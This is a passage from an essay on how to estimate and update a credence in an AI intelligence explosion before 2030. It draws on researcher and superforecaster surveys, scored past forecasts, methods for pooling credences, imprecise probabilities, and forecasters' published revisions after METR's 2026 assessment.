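Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report much of this, and Ord suggests requiring them to report generation times. A company could also test the most uncertain link directly by giving several research teams the same computing power for experiments but different amounts of AI labour, then comparing how much they discover. If ten times the labour brought almost no additional progress, the case for a software-driven explosion would be much weaker, however quickly AI took over the rest of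 the work.

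## What surveys and scored forecasts are worth

Until companies publish such data, most people will base their credence partly on what others believe. Researchers have collected thousands of opinions about the future of AI, but only a few of their questions are about an intelligence explosion. Most are about when AI will gain some capability, and a predicted date can't substitute for a credence in an explosion.

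### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four waves of its survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave, which had 2,778 participants who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Some questions were about what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

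For one of these questions, respondents read a short version of Good's argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. They rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer among the 299 who saw the question was 41–60%, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

Another group gave a median probability of 20% to explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 80% within thirty years. The 20% can be consistent with the 41–60%, because two years is less than five and the argument claims only that the loop *could* cause a tenfold speed-up. Someone can find the argument broadly correct and still doubt that the speed-up would come so soon.

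These figures assume that high-level machine intelligence has arrived, so they have to be combined with a forecast of when it will arrive. The researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of that by 2027. Multiplying that by 20% gives about a 2% chance of explosive progress by 2029. This is only a rough summary of opinion in 2023, and it omits an important route, since AI could take over AI research long before it can do every job more cheaply than people.

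The dates also depend heavily on wording. Researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but of being able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. The implied wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years when Grace and colleagues asked for the year, and 34 years when they named years and asked for probabilities.

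OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between those waves, while the median answers about an explosion didn't change. Researchers had seen evidence about how soon capable AI might come, but hardly any about what would happen afterwards. These answers are also three years old, so they can't reflect the measurements of 2026.

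### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a more recent source of dates. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panellists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

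The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The chance of such AI by 2050 is about 40% rather than 50%, because the experts give only an 80% chance that it comes at all. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. By 2039 it is about 20%. If an explosion before 2030 would almost certainly bring such AI by 2039, anyone who accepts the 20% can't consistently give that explosion much more than a 20% chance. They could give it any smaller chance, since the panel's answers can't be used to work out how much of the 20% involves an explosion.

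METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey about the acceleration of AI progress itself, under several hypothetical scenarios. The survey included only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, so it was better suited to finding where people disagree than to establishing what experts as a group believe.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey questioned 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

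The 91% is a share of people, not a probability. If every employee thought such a discovery was 60% likely and chose the more likely answer, 100% would say they expected it. A Nobel-level discovery also wouldn't require AI research to speed up. The survey is evidence that people close to the technology expect much more of it, but it doesn't measure their credence in an explosion.

### Individual forecasts in late 2026

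Individuals have given more direct answers. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil put roughly 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would yield AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. These answers are compatible if Erdil thinks AI will either take off soon or improve gradually for many years. A median date is therefore weak evidence about the chance of an early explosion, since another forecaster could share the median of 2040 and give an explosion before 2029 only 2%.

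Kokotajlo, who put the chance of a large software-driven explosion within three years above 50%, belongs to a group that forecasts much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to make even the best human AI researchers dispensable in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. As with the halt in the statement about 2030, counting a slowdown as a "no" would lower the probability. The forecast is also for automated research rather than an explosion.

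News reports often drop these distinctions. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. To form a credence in an explosion, a reader still needs to know how each forecaster expects AI to reach that level and how probable they think an early date is.

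### How past forecasts fared

Nobody can score forecasts of an explosion yet, but many forecasts of ordinary AI progress can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

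Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, and several were still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
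| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. That median was off by almost 28 years on a question in the researchers' own field. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

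These five misses are closer to one mistake about the trend than to five separate mistakes. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and many of Todd's forecasts split the difference between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low.

Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, checked a set of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. About six years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the experts' predictions as a whole "just right".

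Forecasts have been too low mainly for AI's test performance and revenue. Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

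### What the record can correct

The record justifies correcting forecasts of measurable progress, especially those from people who made the errors Todd describes. In the earlier table of premises, this correction affects the premise that AI will take over most AI research in time. Someone who took their date for this from a panel in mid-2025 should probably move it earlier.

The same correction may be too large for a forecast made today, because forecasters have learned from their mistakes. Todd's forecasts improved after 2025. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. But they still seem to expect too little in the short run. In the spring survey, their median forecast was 3.5 hours for the longest task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of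 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of an explosion. A forecaster can be right about next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but an explosion requires the trend to change. The most accurate forecasters in 2025 and 2026 may have been those who trusted the faster trend, and that habit would make them miss a further acceleration or a bottleneck. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that closed within about a year.

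AI forecasting systems face the same gap. They now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how much the systems' performance drops on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. "If AI takes over AI research, will progress keep accelerating?" is a conditional question about an event with no precedent.

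Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked people for 90% confidence ranges on various questions about AI. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them, even though anyone could have given a range from 0 to 100. Readers should therefore discount credences close to 0 or 1 from forecasters who have no record on similar questions.

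### Whose judgement deserves weight?

Staff at the leading companies know things that outsiders don't, because they use unreleased models and can see how much of their own work AI does. That knowledge may become more exclusive, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to keep AI systems with advanced research abilities increasingly to themselves. The academics in that study were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, perhaps partly because they had seen less.

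The experience of company staff is also unusual. In Anthropic's survey, 59% of staff said AI cuts the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Staff experience is better evidence about an explosion in AI research, for which their own occupation is the relevant one, than about jobs in general, because other occupations may not change as fast.

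The usual objection is that AI company leaders profit from excitement about AI. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies may need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key is managing investors' expectations. Such incentives are a good reason to distrust vague promises. They explain less about forecasts that have come true, and Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. But incentives can distort forecasts of an intelligence explosion more, because nobody can check them yet.

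Some of what insiders have said also goes against their commercial interest. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing that development. Such a request would be unlikely in a sales pitch, though a cynic could reply that it advertises how powerful the products are.

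Selection is harder to correct for than incentive. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go and work on it, so a company's staff would have unusually high expectations of AI even if they learned nothing there. The petition's signatories were selected a second time, because they chose to sign. Surveys of academics are also subject to selection, since only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Comparing what the same people believed before and after they joined a company would help separate learning from selection.

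### Independent and all-things-considered credences

A person's independent credence is what they would believe from the arguments alone. Their all-things-considered credence is what they believe after also considering other people's views. Someone who finds the case for an explosion weak might have an independent credence of 3%, notice that several well-informed people disagree, and act on 10%. They could honestly report either figure, but listeners need to know which one they are hearing.

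Suppose three colleagues each independently arrive at a credence of 5%, and a well-known forecaster arrives at 50%. The colleagues respect the forecaster, so each moves halfway, to 27.5%. A newcomer who averages the four reported figures gets 33%, while the four independent credences average only 16%. The newcomer's figure is higher because it includes the forecaster's opinion once directly and again through each colleague.

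Forecasters can also agree because they rely on the same source. The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Davidson all took METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI research is speeding up. They are informed readers, so the fact that none of them dismissed the assessment is some evidence for it. But if METR has misjudged the acceleration, all three forecasts contain the same error. Lifland and colleagues label their forecasts "all-things-considered", so readers can at least tell that the forecasts may already include other people's opinions.

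Deferring to others also requires knowing what they think. Only 10% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, although their forecasts varied widely.

### Pooling four credences

Suppose four people have considered the same statement about an explosion before 2030, and their independent credences are 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean, which is 19%. Another is to convert them to odds and take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the four odds and taking the fourth root:

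$$\left(\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{5}{95}\times\frac{20}{80}\times\frac{50}{50}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.107$$

Odds of 0.107 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 9.7%, roughly half the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is reasonable if you think one of the four has the right model of AI progress but have no idea which. Each then has a 25% chance of having the right model, and the mean is your overall probability, as in the earlier mixture of reference classes. The geometric mean of odds is reasonable if you think all four are interpreting the same kind of evidence with some error. High and low estimates can then cancel out, so that odds of 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 average to even odds.

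The two rules react differently to extreme opinions.

| The four credences | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 19% | 9.7% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 18.8% | 3.3% |
| 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 29% | 16% |

If a sceptic moves from 1% to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls by two-thirds. If a sceptic says zero, the geometric mean becomes zero too, so that answer has far too much influence if the person merely rounded down. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to the most confident believer, whose 50% contributes 12.5 of the 19 percentage points in the top row.

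The two means also differ when new evidence arrives. If all four people accept evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the geometric mean rises from 9.7% to 24%, whether they update before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean the order matters, because updating the pooled 19% gives 41%, while averaging the four updated credences gives 34%. The second figure is lower because it keeps each person's weight at 25%, although the evidence should raise the weights of those who thought an explosion more likely.

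Published surveys involve choices of this kind too. The 2047 date from Grace and colleagues comes from taking the arithmetic mean of the respondents' probability curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and again when they combine the curves. An average of 10% could mean that everybody thinks 10%, or that one respondent in ten is certain and the rest give it no chance.

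Neither averaging rule adds evidence. Suppose two people start from a credence of 10%, and each finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises both to 25%. Both rules then give an average of 25%. That is correct if they found the same report, but if their evidence was independent, the ratios should be multiplied, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 9, or 50%. No formula can distinguish these cases from the two 25% figures alone, so it helps to ask people what changed their minds before averaging their credences.

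## How to report the credence and when to change it

Asking people what changed their minds works only if they recorded what they believed before, and a number alone isn't enough. A forecaster who wrote "5%" a year ago may no longer know which event it referred to, or whether they had already adjusted it for other people's views.

### What to write down

A full report gives the event and its date, the credence as a number, a range, the main reasons, the independent and all-things-considered credences, and the signposts. A signpost is an observable event that the forecaster names in advance, saying how far it would move the credence. The table shows such a report for the statement about 2030, with illustrative figures, as an imaginary forecaster might have written it on 1 October 2026, five weeks before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

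| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and date | Before 1 January 2030, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress, at the average pace of 2020–2024, in twelve months or less, with AI doing most of the research. Void if governments or the leading companies first halt automated research for six months or more. |
| All-things-considered credence | 5% |
| Independent credence | 3% |
| Range | 1% to 15%, the results of all the inputs the forecaster finds defensible |
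| Reasons for | AI does a fast-growing share of research at the leading companies. Central estimates of the returns to research effort are above 1. |
| Reasons against | Experiments may run short of computing power. Little time is left. |
| First signpost | By July 2027, an outside evaluator concludes that a leading company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. Chance: 20%. The credence rises to 17% if this happens and falls to 2% if it doesn't. |
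| Second signpost | By 2028, a company reports that ten times the AI labour, with the same computing power for experiments, brings almost no extra progress. Chance: 10%. The credence falls to 1% if this happens and rises to 5.4% if it doesn't. |

The 5% is the figure to act on, and the 3% is the one to pool with other people's credences. The range needs an explanation because "1% to 15%" could also mean the spread of expert opinion, or where the forecaster expects their credence to be next year.

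Small differences in wording can decide whether a signpost has occurred. METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI, and Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's findings therefore satisfy the first signpost in the table, but they would not have satisfied one that required AI alone to double the pace.

### One number or a range?

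Some philosophers think the forecaster should give only the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of global temperatures rising by more than four degrees by 2080. If your credence in that is 0.75, it's hard to explain why it shouldn't be 0.75001. One explanation is that people can't measure their own beliefs so finely. James M. Joyce holds that thin evidence doesn't support any single number, even for someone with perfect insight into their own mind, and that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

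An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities instead of one number. In the encyclopedia's analogy, the set is a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs. When evidence arrives, every member applies Bayes' rule. If the range is 1% to 15% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, the new range is 4% to 41%, which is much wider even though every member used the same likelihood ratio.

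Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that imprecise credences permit people to turn down free money. Elga's example concerns rain, but the same pattern works for an explosion. Suppose the forecaster with the range of 1% to 15% cares only about money and knows that someone will offer these two bets, one straight after the other:

| | Explosion before 2030 | No explosion before 2030 |
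|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $90 | Win $10 |
| Bet B | Win $95 | Lose $5 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 10%, and Bet B if it is above 5%, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one of them. But the range runs from well below 5% to well above 10%, so each bet looks good to some members of the committee and bad to others. If the forecaster may refuse any bet the members disagree about, the forecaster may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5.

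Elga considers several ways to forbid this. The forecaster could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 8%, but then they would behave exactly like someone with a credence of 8%, and the range would make no difference. They could narrow the range whenever they act, but then putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. Or they could treat refusing Bet A as a commitment to accept Bet B. Elga replies that Bet B has the same possible payouts whether they refused Bet A or were never offered it, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

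In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), Bradley and Steele answer that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it. Elga's objection to imprecise credences also applies only to perfectly rational agents, so it gives no reason to criticise a person who says they can't tell whether their credence is 4% or 6%.

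Another option is to report one number together with its resilience, which is how little more evidence would be likely to change it. If a box holds 5 red balls and 95 white ones, your credence that the next ball will be red is 5%, and only remarkable information about the draw would change it. The forecaster's 5% for an explosion is much less resilient, because they see a one-in-five chance that it will move to 17% by July 2027. Reporting this tells readers how thin the evidence is while still giving them a single number.

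The choice between a number and a range matters in two situations. The first is when a decision's threshold falls inside the range. The ministry in the earlier example should buy its contingency plans if the probability of an explosion exceeds 2%. A credence of 5% is enough to decide, but with a range of 1% to 15% the ministry needs a further rule, such as acting on the highest figure. If the threshold were 0.5% or 20%, the number and the range would lead to the same decision.

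The other situation is when a forecast will be scored. Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting exactly what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) prove in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that no scoring rule can strictly guarantee this for imprecise credences, so people who report only ranges are harder to hold to account. Single credences also have what Carr (2019) calls "elegant, well-understood" rules for how they should change and guide choices. These are good reasons to give a number, with the range beside it, for a forecast that other people will use and later check.

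### Why 5% is not Pascal's mugging

In the usual version of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a trillion times over. You think the chance of repayment is far below one in a trillion, so you refuse. The stranger then raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Since anyone can promise any amount, anyone can exploit you if you decide by a simple expected-value calculation.

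A credence of 5% avoids this problem because it can justify precautions without astronomical stakes. A precaution that costs 2 million is worth buying at 5% if it would prevent a loss of more than 40 million. At a probability of one in a trillion, the loss would have to exceed two billion billion. The forecaster's 5% can also change with evidence, unlike the mugger's claim, which can't be checked. The report lists findings that would lower the 5% to 1% or 2%.

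Extremely small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. In an imaginary dialogue in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith 2023), someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato says one in $10^{50}$, and a moment later one in $10^{40}$. The second answer is ten billion times higher, although the speaker has learned nothing new. Intuition can't distinguish such numbers, so an argument that depends on one of them needs more than intuition to support it.

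High stakes can make an improbable event worth preparing for, but they don't make it more probable. In the calculation for the ministry, the size of the loss affects the threshold for acting but not the credence. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 0.1% chance should report 0.1% and argue that the consequences justify acting anyway, rather than raise the figure to 5% to reflect how serious they would be. Describing a more extreme event raises the stakes but usually lowers the probability, as in the earlier comparison of wordings.

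### Why the expected revision is zero

The figures attached to a signpost can't be chosen freely. Let $X$ be the explosion and $E$ the signpost. The rules of probability require that

$$P(X)=P(E)\,P(X\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(X\mid \text{not }E)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the forecaster could end up with, weighted by how likely each is. The average future credence therefore has to equal the present one. For the first signpost, with $x$ as the credence if it doesn't occur,

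$$0.05=0.2\times0.17+0.8\times x$$

This gives $x = 0.02$, so the credence must fall to 2% if no such finding appears by July 2027. A 20% chance of rising by 12 percentage points balances an 80% chance of falling by 3.

People often skip the second half of this calculation. They say a dramatic finding would raise their credence to 17%, but its absence would leave them at 5%. Their average future credence would then be 7.4%, so they should either report 7.4% today or be willing to go below 5% if the finding doesn't come.

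Carlsmith points out that the chance that your credence will ever grow to $x$ times its present size can't be more than $1/x$. If a forecaster at 5% had a 60% chance of reaching 10%, those cases alone would bring their average future credence to at least 6%, when it should equal their current 5%. From 5%, the chance of ever reaching 20% is at most 25%, and the chance of ever reaching 50% is at most 10%.

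The limit is a demanding test for very low credences. Someone who gives an explosion a 0.1% chance has to be at least 98% sure that no evidence will ever raise their credence to 5%. Carlsmith applies the test to the one-in-five-million chance that Thorstad once gave to an existential catastrophe from AI. Someone with that credence can give at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. The limit also constrains near-certainty, since someone who is 99.99% sure can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

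Frequent swings in a credence are suspicious too. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent reasoner at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and from there at most a seven-in-eight chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making ten such round trips is less than half a per cent. A forecaster whose credence rises and falls with each week's news is probably reacting to mood or to the last argument they heard.

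### Revisions you can already foresee

Even when the expected revision is zero, one direction can be more likely than the other. In the signpost example, a fall is four times as likely as a rise. A sceptic can also think they will probably become more worried. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' chance of dying is 8%. They will probably see no sign, and their chance of dying will then rise to 10%, though they will still probably survive.

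Some views about an intelligence explosion have this structure. With the middle values from the earlier table of premises, AI has a 50% chance of taking over most research in time, and the credence in an explosion is 5.6%. If AI does take over, the credence should double to 11.2%. If the forecaster finds automated laboratories so alarming that they jump to 40%, automation alone can't justify the jump. Either they have learned something else or the 5.6% was too low from the start.

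Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind in 2021 by giving an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 a 5% chance and the necessary advanced AI systems a 65% chance of existing by then. These figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems had arrived. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened when facing them than an 8% chance would warrant, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

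You can test your credence by imagining the evidence in detail and asking what you would believe after seeing it. Suppose you agree today to sell a ticket for $20 if AI takes over most research, and the ticket pays $100 if an explosion follows. The price seems generous if your conditional credence is 11%. But if you expect to value the ticket at $40 when AI takes over most research, you should use 40% in today's calculation, unless you have reason to distrust your future reaction. People who are afraid of flying, for example, shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on board.

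If the earlier credence was a bad one, Carlsmith recommends simply admitting the mistake. The limits on revision assume that the earlier credence was sensible, so they are no reason to stay close to a bad number for the sake of consistency.

A forecaster can also foresee revising the credence as time passes. If the forecast has a fixed deadline, each month without an explosion removes some of the ways it could come true. Suppose a forecaster begins 2027 at 5% and afterwards learns only that no explosion has happened yet. How far their credence should fall depends on when they expected the explosion to happen.

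| Date reached without an explosion | Chance spread evenly over the three years | Chance split 10%, 30% and 60% between 2027, 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 January 2028 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 January 2029 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1 January 2030 | 0% | 0% |

Three uneventful years barely change the credence that an explosion will happen at some point. If it began at 50%, it would fall only to about 47%. Forecasters who still say "5% in the next three years" each January may have updated, but each forecast covers a different three-year period, and they should say so.

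### An update on a doubled pace

In November 2026, METR's assessment met the imaginary forecaster's first signpost. If the finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, the forecaster's odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which raises the credence from 5% to about 17%. Other ratios and starting credences give very different results.

| Likelihood ratio | From 1% | From 5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 7.3% | 27% |
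| 2 | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 17% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 34% | 71% |

To defend a ratio, the forecaster has to state the two probabilities behind it. The figures in the October report imply both. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the finding was $0.2\times0.17/0.05$, or 68%, if an explosion was coming before 2030, and $0.2\times0.83/0.95$, or about 17%, if it wasn't. A critic can then dispute either probability. Naam, for example, could argue that the second is too low because useful coding tools might well double the pace once without starting a self-sustaining loop. If that raises the second probability to 34%, the ratio falls to 2 and the credence rises only to 9.5%.

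The ratio should also allow for the possibility that the finding is wrong. Suppose a real doubling caused by AI is 60% likely by now if an explosion is coming and 10% likely otherwise, which gives a ratio of 6. Suppose also that an evaluator would report such a doubling 90% of the time when it is real and 15% of the time when it isn't, perhaps because of one unusual model or extra chips. The chance of a report is then $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.15$, or 60%, if an explosion is coming and $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.15$, or 22.5%, otherwise. The ratio for the report is therefore only 2.7, which raises a credence of 5% to 12%.

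One can also check the result by updating each premise separately. The earlier ratios of 4 for automation and 1.5 for feedback combine to give a ratio of about 2.1 for the explosion as a whole, which would raise a credence of 5% to 10%. Strong evidence for one premise is weaker evidence for a claim that also depends on the others. Someone who prefers an overall ratio of 4 has to explain what else METR's findings support, such as the absence of bottlenecks.

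It is better to write these probabilities down before the evidence arrives. Afterwards, the outcome tends to seem as if it was always likely, and the forecaster can choose whichever ratio gives a comfortable answer.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published revisions to its forecasts often enough for others to study them. The forecasts are mostly about the automation of research, so they are more relevant to the first premise in the earlier table than to the explosion. Until August 2026, the project's main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

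| Published | Kokotajlo's median date | Lifland's median date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model with smaller gains from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can complete |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

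The later dates in December came mostly from better modelling, not from new data. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, which had neglected diminishing returns to software research, among other things. Eli Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and data shortages. Publishing both dates let readers see how much judgement had changed the model's result.

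The December post also listed evidence that would change Daniel Kokotajlo's mind. Continued or faster growth on benchmarks, or AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026, would bring his dates forward. Revenue growth of twofold or less would push them back. He also wanted reliable measurements of how much AI speeds up coding. Readers could tell which way the evidence would move his dates, but mostly not by how much.

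The next two revisions followed that list fairly closely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's time horizon, which was doubling about every four months rather than the 5.5 they had assumed, and Anthropic's revenue, which was still growing tenfold a year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the measure of coding speed that Kokotajlo had wanted. Their three methods gave similar dates, so they changed their forecasts only slightly but became somewhat more confident in them.

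The zero-revision rule applies to probabilities, not medians, so Kokotajlo didn't necessarily break it in December. He left his median unchanged even though he had private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected his next revision to go that way. If coding automation has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 60% chance of arriving in 2040, the median is 2040, and news that settles which year is right can only leave the median there or bring it forward. But he couldn't consistently expect his probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, to rise on average.

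The forecasters made a much larger change in November, when they concluded that AI would probably make even the best human researchers dispensable in 2027. The project calls such AI a Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change.

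They had not named such a report as a signpost, but their model had implied it was unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. This is a good record of how surprised they were, but surprise alone doesn't determine how much they should update. If the finding had a 7% chance with an explosion on the way and a 1% chance without one, its likelihood ratio is 7. If the chances were 5% and 3%, the ratio is only 1.7.

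To update the model, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This estimate relies on rare outcomes of a model that had just made a bad prediction, and the model may have had errors besides its parameters. When they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several used the same figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why the model had failed.

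### Greenblatt's and Patel's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt instead lowered his probabilities in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of 2025, he gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. By August, they were about 15% and 45%. Because the probabilities refer to fixed dates, readers can calculate how strong the evidence must have been. Moving from 25% to 15% requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, and moving from 50% to 45% requires about 0.82.

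Greenblatt had argued that 2025 might bring very fast progress, with AI perhaps completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Progress was faster than the historical average but much slower than that, so Greenblatt lowered the probabilities. A reader objected that this was too much to infer from one disappointing model, GPT-5. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 was mainly the occasion for writing up a year's worth of evidence.

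Greenblatt then expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days, whereas by April 2026 Kokotajlo estimated four months. The difference doesn't make the earlier revision a mistake, because evidence can be misleading for a while. A forecaster can justify raising a credence when an expected development appears only if they would have lowered it had the development failed to appear.

Patel changed position furthest in the shortest time. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but by November expected it by 2030. In June 2025, Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) had emphasised AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as people do. Anyone waiting for that obstacle to be overcome would have been watching for AI that learns at work. The November essay instead begins with measurements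 of faster research and AI's success in mathematics. It also cites spending on coding agents by the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers, which rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

Patel was right to count the solved Millennium Prize problem as evidence, even though it was unforeseen. But readers have no earlier statement of how much such a solution should matter, so they have to judge its strength knowing that it happened. If Patel had written down in 2025 how likely such a solution was by late 2026, both with and without an explosion on the way, the likelihood ratio would have been fixed before anyone knew whether a problem would be solved.
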